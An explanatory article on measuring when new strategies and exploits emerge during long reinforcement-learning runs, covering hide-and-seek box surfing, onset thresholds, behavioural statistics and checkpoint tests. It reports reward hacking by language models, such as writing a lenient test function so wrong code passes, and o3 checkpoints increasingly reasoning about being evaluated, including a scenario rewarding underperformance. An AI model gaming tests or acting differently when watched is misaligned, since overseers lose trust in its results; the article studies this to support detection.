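# Measuring when new strategies emerge in long reinforcement-learning runs

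## Strategies, exploits and the dates that matter in a training run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Engineers have trained agents this way to play games, to control simulated robots and, more recently, to make language models better at solving mathematics and programming problems. An agent may follow one strategy for most of a long run and then switch to another within a small part of it, and sometimes the new strategy exploits a mistake in the task. Dating such a switch requires a definition of when it happened, and researchers have used different definitions.

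The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, with episodes of 240 timesteps. The hiders receive a reward of 1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, an episode is usually one written answer, with one reward at the end.

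Training alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. Each round is a training step, and the experience used in it is a batch. Units vary between studies. Baker and colleagues measure batches in chunks of ten timesteps and date strategies by episode, while most language-model studies measure batches in answers and date strategies by training step. A run with 10,000 episodes per step reaches its millionth episode at step 100, and a run with 1,000 per step reaches it at step 1,000, so dates from different studies are hard to compare until they are converted to a common unit. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training, which researchers can use to test what the agent could do at that time.

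A competitive game also requires an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Its developers kept the older opponents because an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle other styles of play. Self-play complicates measurement because the opponent changes along with the agent, so the task late in a run differs from the task at the start.

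### PPO and GRPO

Two training methods recur in the research on emerging strategies. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, PPO, which Baker and colleagues used for hide-and-seek. The current policy first plays to collect a batch of experience. For each action in the batch, the algorithm then estimates an advantage A, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, typically supplies the expectation. Several rounds of updates on the same batch make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

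Repeated updates on the same data can push the policy too far. PPO therefore works with the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage adds nothing more to this objective once its probability passes 0.12. The formula removes the incentive for a larger change, though it does not forbid one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any restraint.

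*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate of expected reward with a comparison within a group of answers. The model writes several answers to the same question (64 in that study), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 63 of 64 answers to a hard question fail and earn 0, while one earns 1 by cheating. The mean is 1/64 and the standard deviation about 0.124, so the cheating answer has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure one of about −0.13. If half the answers had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1. If all 64 earn the same reward, honestly or not, every advantage is zero. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on questions that the model cannot yet solve.

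### Strategies and exploits

A strategy is a way of earning reward that an observer can tell apart from other ways by what the agent does. For example, seekers who chase hiders in the open follow a different strategy from seekers who climb a ramp into the hiders' shelter, and an observer can tell the two apart by how the ramps move. An exploit is a strategy that earns reward through a flaw in the environment or the reward rather than by doing the intended task. Baker and colleagues found an exploit called "box surfing", in which seekers stand on a box and move it across the floor, because the simulator lets them propel themselves without touching the ground.

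Exploits are possible because the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, seldom matches the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the reward signal in such training as a proxy at best. Whether a strategy is an exploit or an ingenious solution depends on what the designers intended, which the reward does not record. For example, the seekers get the same reward for climbing a ramp as for surfing on a box.

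Researchers must also define which episodes count as using an exploit. In *SimHack*, one of the coding environments in Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), the prompt states that a function called "run_tests" will evaluate the solution but does not show the function, so the model can write its own lenient version. Deng and colleagues count an episode as hacking if the lenient test passes wrong code, and also if the model wrote a harmful test but its code was correct. Counting only episodes in which wrong code earned its reward by cheating would give a lower exploit rate (the share of episodes at a given training step that use the exploit) from the same data.

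### Four measurements on one curve

Imagine a run in which every training step uses 10,000 episodes and the exploit spreads as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Training step | Episodes with the exploit | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 49 and earlier | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 150 | 35 | 0.35% |
| 200 | 200 | 2% |
| 225 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 260 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 300 | 9,300 | 93% |

The first occurrence is the first episode in which the strategy appears, whether or not anyone notices it. Here it falls at step 50, where a researcher who reads 100 randomly chosen episodes from that step has only a 1% chance of seeing it. By step 200, a researcher who reads the same number has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one case.

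Onset is the first training step at which the strategy's rate, or another stated signal, passes a stated threshold. With a threshold of 2%, onset in this run is step 200. Dominance means that at least half of the episodes use the strategy, and the run reaches it at step 260.

Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and dominance, so it depends on the alarm as much as on the exploit. In this run, a monitor that caught the single episode at step 50 would give its operators 210 steps to act. An alarm when the exploit reaches 2% would give them 60 steps, and one at 10% would give them 35. Waiting for 2% therefore uses up more than two thirds of the time between the exploit's first occurrence and its dominance.

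### How the threshold decides the date

The same run has its onset at step 200, 225 or 260, depending on whether the threshold is 2%, 10% or 50%. All three thresholds are legitimate, but readers can't tell from the word "onset" which one a study used. Deng and colleagues, for instance, use it for the 50% mark, which is dominance. Other rules don't correspond to any fixed percentage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) classifies a model as hacking once its exploiting answers outnumber its correct ones, or once its correctness drops below half the starting model's rate. Under the first condition, the date depends on honest skill as well as on cheating. A model that solves 12% of its tasks is classified as hacking when exploits pass 12%, while a model that solves 45% is classified as hacking only when they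 pass 45%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in real runs. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on answers that a second model graded against written criteria, and deliberately made the grading flawed by adding a bonus of up to 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They put onset at the first step where two signals had both passed their thresholds. One signal was the average gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The other was the share of top-scoring answers that showed the feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They applied all twelve pairs of thresholds to every run.

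| Feature that earned the bonus | Type of task | Earliest onset | Latest onset | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring closing remarks | Health questions | 68 | 79 | 11 |
| Particular closing phrases | Health questions | 91 | 95 | 4 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 115 | 161 | 46 |
| Three-part layout | Following instructions | 301 | 443 | 142 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 466 | 6 |
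| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 492 | 14 |

The choice of threshold hardly mattered when the exploit spread abruptly, but it moved the date by 142 steps for the three-part layout, which spread slowly. The favoured words appeared occasionally before the model relied on them, which also made their date less certain. Yet the six ranges do not overlap, so the order of these runs is the same under all twelve pairs. That helps anyone who only needs to know which exploit came first, although with only one run for each setting, we cannot tell whether a repeat would preserve the order.

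A bare threshold can also mislead because of chance. If a run has only 100 episodes per step and the underlying exploit rate is 1%, about one step in four will contain two or more exploits by luck, so a 2% threshold on the raw counts will soon produce a false onset. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by averaging each signal over a five-step window, which made the date somewhat less precise.

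### Phase shifts and phase transitions

Baker and colleagues describe "phase shifts" in the strategy of their hide-and-seek agents. A phase shift is a qualitative change in the agents' behaviour during a single training run, and it can be dated to a point in that run.

The "phase transitions" that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* are mainly differences between separately trained agents with networks of different sizes, rather than changes within a single training run. In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a side road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small networks let their car merge. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the side road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. The proxy reward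 went up and the true reward fell sharply.

This transition appears between two sizes of network rather than within a single agent's training. The comparison cannot show whether the larger networks also began by merging and switched halfway through training, or never merged at all. Answering that would require examining a series of checkpoints from a large agent's run. Pan and colleagues did compare a checkpoint from the first 1% of training with the one that had the highest proxy reward, but they did so to measure how closely the proxy and the true reward moved together. Comparing network sizes can help show whether a more capable agent is more likely to end up with an exploit, but not at which training step the exploit appears.

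### Why a rising reward curve is not enough

The average reward, which every run records, can't on its own show when the switch happens, because it combines different kinds of episodes. Suppose an honest solution and an exploit each receive a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0. An average of 0.6 could then mean that the agent solves 60% of its tasks, that it solves 40% and cheats on 20%, or that it solves 10% and cheats on 50%. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 could mean that the agent is getting better at its old strategy or that an exploit is taking over. The coding tasks of Deng and colleagues have this property, because code that passes the genuine tests and code that passes only the rigged one receive the same full reward.

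The reward curve is even harder to interpret in self-play. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat curve can mean that both teams have stopped learning or that both are improving at the same pace. A new skill doesn't always raise the reward, either. After the hiders learned to lock the boxes to prevent surfing, their reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues suggest this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Chess-style ratings, which compare an agent with its earlier versions, show that it has become stronger, but not whether it found something new or got better at what it already did.

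In the runs where Wang and colleagues found hacking, the proxy reward kept climbing while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. That divergence is a much better sign of trouble than a rising proxy reward alone. But they could measure the reward without the bonus only because they had planted the flaw themselves. In ordinary training of this sort, the true reward is usually unobservable. Even a clear divergence doesn't show which behaviour caused it, so their definition of onset also required a count of the answers that showed the feature.

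## Behavioural statistics from long hide-and-seek runs

Average reward alone cannot show when a new strategy emerged, so researchers usually have to measure the behaviour itself. A behavioural statistic is a number they compute from what agents do in an episode, such as how far a box moved. Baker and colleagues tracked eight such statistics over roughly 500 million episodes of hide-and-seek and compared them with the strategies they saw the agents use. Their evidence is observational. They did not plant an exploit in the game or know beforehand how many strategies the runs would produce.

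### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly generated walls and rooms. The arena contains two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can move along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock that object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The first 96 of the 240 timesteps are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena. Agents earn rewards for hiding and seeking only in the remaining 144 timesteps. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives a reward of −10. Agents get no reward for interacting with boxes or ramps, so they have a reason to move them only if that helps them hide or seek.

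### Six strategies in 500 million episodes

At first the hiders run and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learn to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders learn to defend themselves by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there.

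Box surfing appears after 380 million episodes in total. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the hiders' shelter. The box moves with the seeker only if the seeker grips it. The hiders eventually respond by locking every box before they build their shelter. Baker and colleagues do not say in their text when this surf defence appears, but Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts it at 458 million episodes. The same article puts box surfing at "almost 390 million" games, slightly later than the paper does.

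| Strategy | Approximate date, in millions of episodes | Statistic that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | None of the eight |
| Fort building | 25 | Box movement and locked boxes in the preparation phase (large rise) |
| Ramp use | 100 | Ramp movement after the preparation phase (rise) |
| Ramp defence | 110 | Ramp movement and locked ramps in the preparation phase |
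| Box surfing | 380 | Box movement after the preparation phase (slight rise) |
| Surf defence | 458 | Locked boxes in the preparation phase (rise) |

These dates are very unevenly spaced. No new strategy on the list appeared for about 270 million episodes between ramp defence and box surfing, which is more than half of the run. Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four strategies had not surprised them. OpenAI wrote in its post on the study that it had not known the environment supported some of the later strategies.

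If the researchers had stopped at 300 million episodes, they would have seen 190 million episodes of apparent stability and no box surfing. Statisticians call such a run censored, because it shows only that the strategy takes longer to emerge than the run lasted. A long period without new strategies was therefore poor evidence that the agents had finished exploring the game.

### What the eight statistics measure

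Four of the statistics are distances in metres. For each episode, Baker and colleagues recorded the furthest that any box moved and the furthest that any ramp moved, both over the whole game and during the preparation phase alone. The other four count the locked boxes and locked ramps at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode.

Measuring the preparation phase separately helps to show which team was responsible, because the seekers cannot move then and the hiders must have caused any movement or locking. When the hiders learned to build forts, box movement and the number of locked boxes both rose strongly in the preparation phase. When the seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main phase instead. The hiders carry out ramp defence before the seekers can move, so it can be tracked by how far ramps travel and how many are locked during preparation.

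The count of locked boxes also rose when the hiders began to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues also used the count to study teamwork, and found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is some evidence that the hiders divided the work, though the count grew much more slowly than the team size, perhaps because a single hider could already lock most of the boxes in games with few of them.

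The average number of locked boxes is an imperfect measure of this defence, because the number of boxes varies from game to game and a seeker needs only one unlocked box to surf. An average of four could come from hiders who lock every box in games with few boxes, or from hiders who always leave at least one unlocked. The share of games in which every box is locked at the end of the preparation phase would track the defence more closely, but only someone who already knew about surfing would have had a reason to compute it.

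### Why box surfing barely showed

Box surfing is the clearest exploit among the six strategies, but it produced only a slight increase in box movement during the main phase. Baker and colleagues don't say why the increase was so small. It may be because the statistic records only the box that moved furthest, and the hiders had already been moving boxes for hundreds of millions of episodes by this stage.

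Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hider drags a box 6 metres in every game, and that in one game out of five a seeker uses the surfing exploit to move a different box 8 metres. The average maximum rises only from 6 metres to 6.4. If the seeker surfs only 5 metres, the average does not change. The same small rise could also come from hiders carrying their boxes a little further, so a researcher who watched only this curve would have had little reason to look at the games themselves.

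The distances also have no direction. A seeker who pushes a ramp 5 metres towards a fort and a hider who drags it 5 metres away add the same amount to ramp movement. The preparation phase helps to tell these two cases apart, but it can't distinguish between two things that the hiders do in the same phase. Pictures in Quanta Magazine show hiders protecting themselves from ramps either by taking them inside the fort or by locking them far away. Both could produce similar distances and the same number of locked ramps, so the statistics could miss the difference between them. That difference made surfing possible, because the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and a seeker can still reach a ramp at the edge of the play area but not one inside the fort.

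Baker and colleagues also plotted the paths of agents and objects in sample games for each strategy. These plots do show the direction of movement, but someone has to inspect them, and a few games out of hundreds of millions cannot show how often each strategy occurs.

### How firm the dates are

The curves of the eight statistics are marked with numbered bands for the six phases, but Baker and colleagues give no rule for where one band ends and the next begins, such as a minimum share of episodes with box surfing or a set rise in box movement above its earlier average. The figure of 380 million is therefore neither a first occurrence nor an onset at a stated threshold, and it could fall before or after box surfing became dominant. Readers cannot work out from these dates how much warning an alarm could have given before box surfing became common.

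Where the boundaries are drawn matters less for the long intervals than for the short ones. Moving a boundary by 20 million episodes would barely change the gap between ramp defence and box surfing. The gap between ramp use and ramp defence is only 10 million episodes, or 2% of the run, so a different way of drawing the boundaries could easily double or remove it.

The published curves average three runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so results from runs with otherwise identical settings differ only by chance. Averaging can make an abrupt switch look gradual. If the hiders in three runs began to lock both ramps at 100, 110 and 130 million episodes, the average number of locked ramps would climb from 0 to 2 in three steps spread over 30 million episodes, even though each run changed abruptly. Baker and colleagues guard against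 this by drawing each run as a dotted line beside the average, but they give a single time for each strategy's emergence, without a range.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a strategy would emerge. Even if all three reached box surfing, the true rate could be well below 100%, because a strategy that emerges in only 37% of runs would appear in all three about one time in twenty. The order of the strategies is more certain than their frequency, since a defence against ramps is of little use before anyone climbs them, and surfing needs both a box and a ramp.

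Baker and colleagues argue that each strategy pressured the other team to develop the next one. The sequence fits that account well, particularly the hiders' quick response to ramp use, but the claim is still an inference from the order of events. One could test it directly by freezing the seekers' policy before they learn to use ramps, continuing to train the hiders, and checking whether the hiders learn to lock the ramps anyway. The study's comparisons of batch sizes and game variants are more relevant to the conditions under which strategies emerge than to whether each strategy led to the next.

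### What reward and ratings leave out

The hiders' reward is a particularly poor guide to surf defence. If the reward kept falling because smaller teams ran out of time, as Baker and colleagues suspect, surf defence may have helped some teams even as the average fell. Suppose that teams of one, two and three hiders are equally common, and that the reward of three-hider teams rises by 6 while the rewards of one-hider and two-hider teams fall by 9 and 6. The overall average then falls by 3, which hides the three-hider teams' improvement. Plotting reward separately for each team size would test this explanation.

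Ratings solve part of this problem. The Elo system, which chess players use, estimates each player's strength from the results of games. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, extended it to teams by adding up the ratings of the members. If D is one team's total rating minus the other's, the formula gives the first team's chance of winning as

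1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. A team of seekers could gain that lead over its earlier version by learning to surf on boxes or by chasing a little faster, so the rating can't distinguish a new strategy from a small improvement to an old one. Baker and colleagues point out that TrueSkill, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, has the same limitation.

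A rating can even stay the same while the strategy changes completely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from always choosing rock to always choosing paper keeps the same rating against a balanced mix of opponents, because both strategies win, lose and draw equally often.

### Grouping behaviour automatically in Capture the Flag

In the hide-and-seek study, people chose to measure how agents used boxes and ramps. Jaderberg and colleagues tried to leave more of the work of choosing what to measure to an algorithm. They trained agents on a version of Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Training lasted about 450,000 five-minute games. Hide-and-seek training had about a thousand times as many episodes but only about sixty times as many timesteps, because its episodes were shorter.

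The researchers had each agent they analysed play 1,000 episodes against scripted opponents of fixed skill. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate, which room it was in and who held each flag, giving 1,680 values per clip. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each clip into 128 numbers from which it could approximately reconstruct the original. Finally, they used a Gaussian mixture model to group 400,000 of the compressed clips into 32 overlapping clusters.

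Many of the 32 groups matched tactics that people recognise. Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to return appeared early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared, while defence of the home base became more common again towards the end. Unlike the hide-and-seek dates, this record shows the decline of strategies as well as their arrival. Because the opponents are fixed, differences between two checkpoints come from the agents under study. However, a tactic that helps only against stronger opponents may never appear in the recordings.

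The shares of the 32 groups together form a behavioural fingerprint of an agent. Jaderberg and colleagues compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of shares p and q is

√(1 − Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the groups. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two agents have no behaviour in common. By this measure, the play of human participants was closest to that of the agent after 200,000 games, less than halfway through its training.

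The researchers did not use the distance as an alarm, but its sensitivity to new behaviours would suit one. If a behaviour grows from nothing to 2% of clips at the expense of another, the distance is about 0.10. If a behaviour grows from 40% to 42% of clips, the distance is about 0.014. The distance is roughly seven times as large for the new behaviour, and nobody needs to have named that behaviour first.

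That advantage disappears if the algorithm doesn't put the new behaviour in its own group. With 400,000 clips and 32 groups, the average group contains 12,500 clips. A tactic that occurs in one clip in a thousand contributes about 400, which the algorithm may well merge into a larger group of similar clips. The method was also retrospective, because the researchers pooled the recordings of all the agents they analysed before forming the groups. A monitor that ran during training would have to use groups formed before the new strategy existed.

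People still chose the 56 features. If a similar method in hide-and-seek recorded which objects were moving and which agents were near them, but not whether an agent was off the ground, a seeker on top of a box might look the same as a seeker pushing it. Two-second clips could also miss surfing, because it involves fetching a box, climbing a ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it, and each part on its own could resemble something the seekers had done before.

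### Strategies that nobody has imagined

Researchers who know about box surfing can easily measure it by replaying episodes from saved checkpoints and counting those in which a seeker rides a box it is gripping. This would give an exploit rate for each checkpoint, an onset at any chosen threshold, and a range of dates within which the first surfing episode probably fell. For a known strategy, this kind of count dates the switch far better than reward, a rating or the greatest distance any box moved. Its precision depends mainly on the interval between checkpoints and the number of episodes replayed from each one.

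Nobody had a reason to write that statistic before seeing a seeker surf, and a general measure could catch the exploit only if surfing happened to change it substantially. Baker and colleagues also describe hiders who ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. A hider that keeps running with a box would push the maximum box distance far beyond what is possible inside the play area, so that statistic could have exposed this exploit at once, even though it hardly changed when seekers surfed. Researchers can improve their chances by tracking many general quantities, including height, speed and position, but each is another curve that may drift for harmless reasons.

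OpenAI expects that designing enough such statistics will become difficult and laborious as environments grow. Its researchers proposed adding transfer tests, which are separate tasks that measure what an agent has learned. But like the statistics, these tests start from a list of abilities that people expect agents to acquire.

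## Transfer and intelligence tests on saved checkpoints

Baker and colleagues built five transfer tests, which they called intelligence tests, using the same actions and kinds of objects as hide-and-seek. The agent takes each test alone, so the researchers put zeros in the inputs that normally describe other hiders and the preparation phase.

### The five tests

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
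| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right and disappear behind walls, then report how many went each way | Accuracy of the answer |
| Lock and Return | Find the only box in an arena of six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | +5 for locking the box, then +1 for each timestep at the start |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to cross between three rooms without doors | +5 for each correct lock, then +1 for each timestep with all four locked |
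| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Distance between boxes and sites, with a bonus for finishing |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | −0.001 at each timestep for every one of 100 rays from the room's edges that hits the cylinder |

In the last four tests, Baker and colleagues fine-tune the checkpoint, which means training it further on the new task. They first reset the network's final layer, which converts the output of the earlier layers into a probability for each action, to random values. Even a hider that was expert at building forts therefore starts the test without a trained way to choose actions, and the score measures how useful the remaining layers are for learning the task.

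Object Counting involves no actions. The researchers froze the policy and trained a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory, so this test is a probe of internal activations.

The study compared hide-and-seek agents with two baselines, a randomly initialized network and a network trained on an exploration reward. That reward was 0.1/√N for the Nth visit to a state, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first. Baker and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds, except Construction from Blueprint, which had six because its results varied more.

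The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher reward than both baselines on Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction from Blueprint. On Object Counting they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. On Shelter Construction they reached the same final reward as the random network but took slightly longer. That result is surprisingly poor because Shelter Construction is the test most like the fort building that the hiders had practised for hundreds of millions of episodes.

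Baker and colleagues believe the agents' skills were entangled, meaning the network had not learned them in separate parts that it could easily reuse. For example, a hider's ability to build might depend on seekers being present. They conjecture that the three better results came from reusing general features, such as a representation of where objects are, and that doing well on the other two would have required reusing whole skills. This is plausible, but resetting the final layer may also have removed part of what the agents knew about building.

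### When did tool use begin?

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues ran the tests on a policy from each of the six phases of hide-and-seek, which is the most important comparison for dating new strategies. The Lock and Return score rose with every phase, and the phase 6 policy did 20% better than the phase 1 policy. In Object Counting, the phase 1 policy did much better than every later policy and every baseline. Scores on the two building tests had little relation to the phases. The phase 1 policy did about as well as the others, although it came from before the agents used any tools.

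The hiders began to build forts in phase 2, and the seekers began to use ramps in phase 3. An observer who saw these scores but none of the games would wrongly conclude from the building tests either that the agents could use tools from the beginning or that hide-and-seek never taught them to.

Lock and Return would not help much either, because its score rises in every phase and so does not show in which phase tool use began. The agents' memory or navigation probably did improve, since if the phases made no difference and the six scores varied independently, they would come out in rising order only one time in 720.

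The Object Counting score does change sharply at the right moment, after phase 1, but it falls, and the test doesn't require the agent to touch a box. The observer would think the agents had forgotten something and would have no reason to suspect that they had started building forts. Among the agents trained to explore, those that handled objects better did worse on Object Counting, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the test measures something only loosely related to tool use.

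Sequential Lock is the only one of the five tests with ramps, so a jump in its score at phase 3 would have been the best clue to ramp use. Baker and colleagues report that scores on the navigation and memory tasks improved over training, but they mention no such jump. Even a clear jump would have been ambiguous, since an agent can also score higher by remembering which boxes it has already tried.

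Fine-tuning may explain why the building tests revealed so little. Both tests give the agent feedback at every timestep, so a policy that has never used a tool can learn to move boxes during the test. The final score then mixes what the checkpoint could already do with what it learned during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute. Running five tests on six policies with three seeds each requires 90 further rounds of training. Testing a 500-million-episode run every 10 million episodes would require 750, and even that would barely separate ramp use from ramp defence, which are only 10 million episodes apart. The main run must either wait for the results or continue without them, and continuing reduces the lead time of any alarm. The tests also would not have covered box surfing, since none of them requires an agent to ride a box.

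### DeepMind's held-out tasks in XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tested agents on new tasks without further training. DeepMind's XLand environment is a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the landscape and the rules of each game. The agent receives its goal, such as "hold a purple sphere", as part of its input, so researchers can set a new task by changing the goal.

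Stooke and colleagues kept 11,746 generated test tasks out of training, along with 42 that people had designed by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag. An average over so many tasks could hide complete failure on some, so they also reported the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward, and its 10th-percentile score relative to the best mix of a set of reference agents. After two of the five rounds of training, the agent earned some reward on 91% of the tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. By the end, the figures were 95% and 82%. They judged the tasks on which the agent still earned no reward to be impossible even for a human.

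Such scores show that an agent has become more capable, but not that it has changed strategy. A smaller experiment by Stooke and colleagues came closer to showing a change in strategy. They took 13 checkpoints from the last round of training and had every pair play several games in 1,000 different worlds. In one game, an agent could move either of two spheres to its target, while the other player needed one of them for its own goal. Later checkpoints more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward. Counting the choices on a fixed task revealed this change, which the score alone could have missed.

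XLand also shows how fine-tuning can make a skill seem to emerge earlier than it did. In one hand-designed task, the agent has to lead another player onto a particular floor. The final agent earned nothing on this task at first, but it succeeded consistently after 100 million more steps, or about 30 minutes of training. If the checkpoint had been tested only after fine-tuning, it would have appeared to have a skill it didn't yet have. Agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes failed on most of the hand-designed tasks in this comparison, so the earlier training clearly helped the final agent learn the skill quickly, even though it hadn't taught the skill itself.

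### Fixed test suites for language models

Language models also receive their task as input, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same test without retraining it. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes models that learned to gain administrator rights on simulated Linux computers. The researchers trained with each of four versions of the reward for 1,000 steps, testing a checkpoint in 100 held-out runs every 100 steps. In all four cases, held-out success peaked at 87–90% and fell to 75–87% by the end, while success on the training tasks stayed high.

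The researchers interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the models became too specialised in the training scenarios. An exploit that works only in the training environment would produce the same pattern, so the scores can show that there is a problem but not what it is. If the held-out tasks had the same flaw as the training tasks, an exploit would count as success on both, and the scores might not diverge.

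Chance also matters with samples of this size. A success rate of 85% measured on 100 runs has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If the true rate were 85% at all ten checkpoints, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average, and the scores after it would look like a decline. A final score of 75% is harder to explain by chance than one of 87%.

Suppose the exploit in the earlier invented run, which spread from 2% of episodes at step 200 to 93% at step 300, fails on the held-out tasks. At step 200 it lowers the held-out score by at most about two points, which is less than the standard error. The next test, at step 300, would show a clear drop, but by then the exploit would have been dominant for 40 steps. More frequent tests would shorten this delay, and larger tests would make a small drop easier to detect.

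*Autorubric* (2026) reports more frequent tests, on 81 fixed prompts every five steps. The average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and had fallen to 0.629 by step 45. The training score also fell late in the run, which suggests general deterioration more than an exploit that was earning reward, though the study does not rule out a flaw in the reward. The paper also notes that step 25 was chosen after the results were known, so the peak describes this run but does not independently confirm that the model was best then.

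A test can show much more clearly when a skill emerged if it closely resembles the training tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to solve puzzles based on the game Manufactoria by writing programs in a notation they had invented. At the start, the model could not solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then only fully correct ones. For about 450 steps after that change, or roughly 350,000 attempts at their default settings, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

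Tests less similar to the training problems might have missed such a change. In transfer tests, Sun and colleagues found that models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills they had learned, but poorly on problems that required an unfamiliar kind of solution. A flat score on a task very different from the training problems is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

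The same approach can measure whether an exploit transfers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat on its own tasks also cheated on two public sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, though less often on the harder LeetCode problems. Running this test on successive checkpoints would show when cheating spread beyond the original tasks. However, the study calculates the cheating rate only among answers that pass the visible tests, so changes in the model's ability to solve problems honestly could also affect the measured date. If the number of cheating answers stays at ten while the number of passing answers rises from 20 to 50, the rate falls from 50% to 20%.

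The choice of what to measure on a fixed test can matter as much as the choice of test. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from running the same evaluations on successive checkpoints of its o3 model, taken during a part of reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. On tests of misbehaviour, the share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but a broader measure of any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario rose on both kinds of test.

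In one scenario, the model could give a safety board false copies of its answers to an earlier survey. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change, even as the model reasoned more and more about oversight and reward. Scoring only its actions would have revealed little of this shift. The shift also makes later scores harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

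Small differences between tests also affected the result. In another scenario, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training. It did not increase significantly when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent deployment, so a suite with only the reversed version would have missed the increase.

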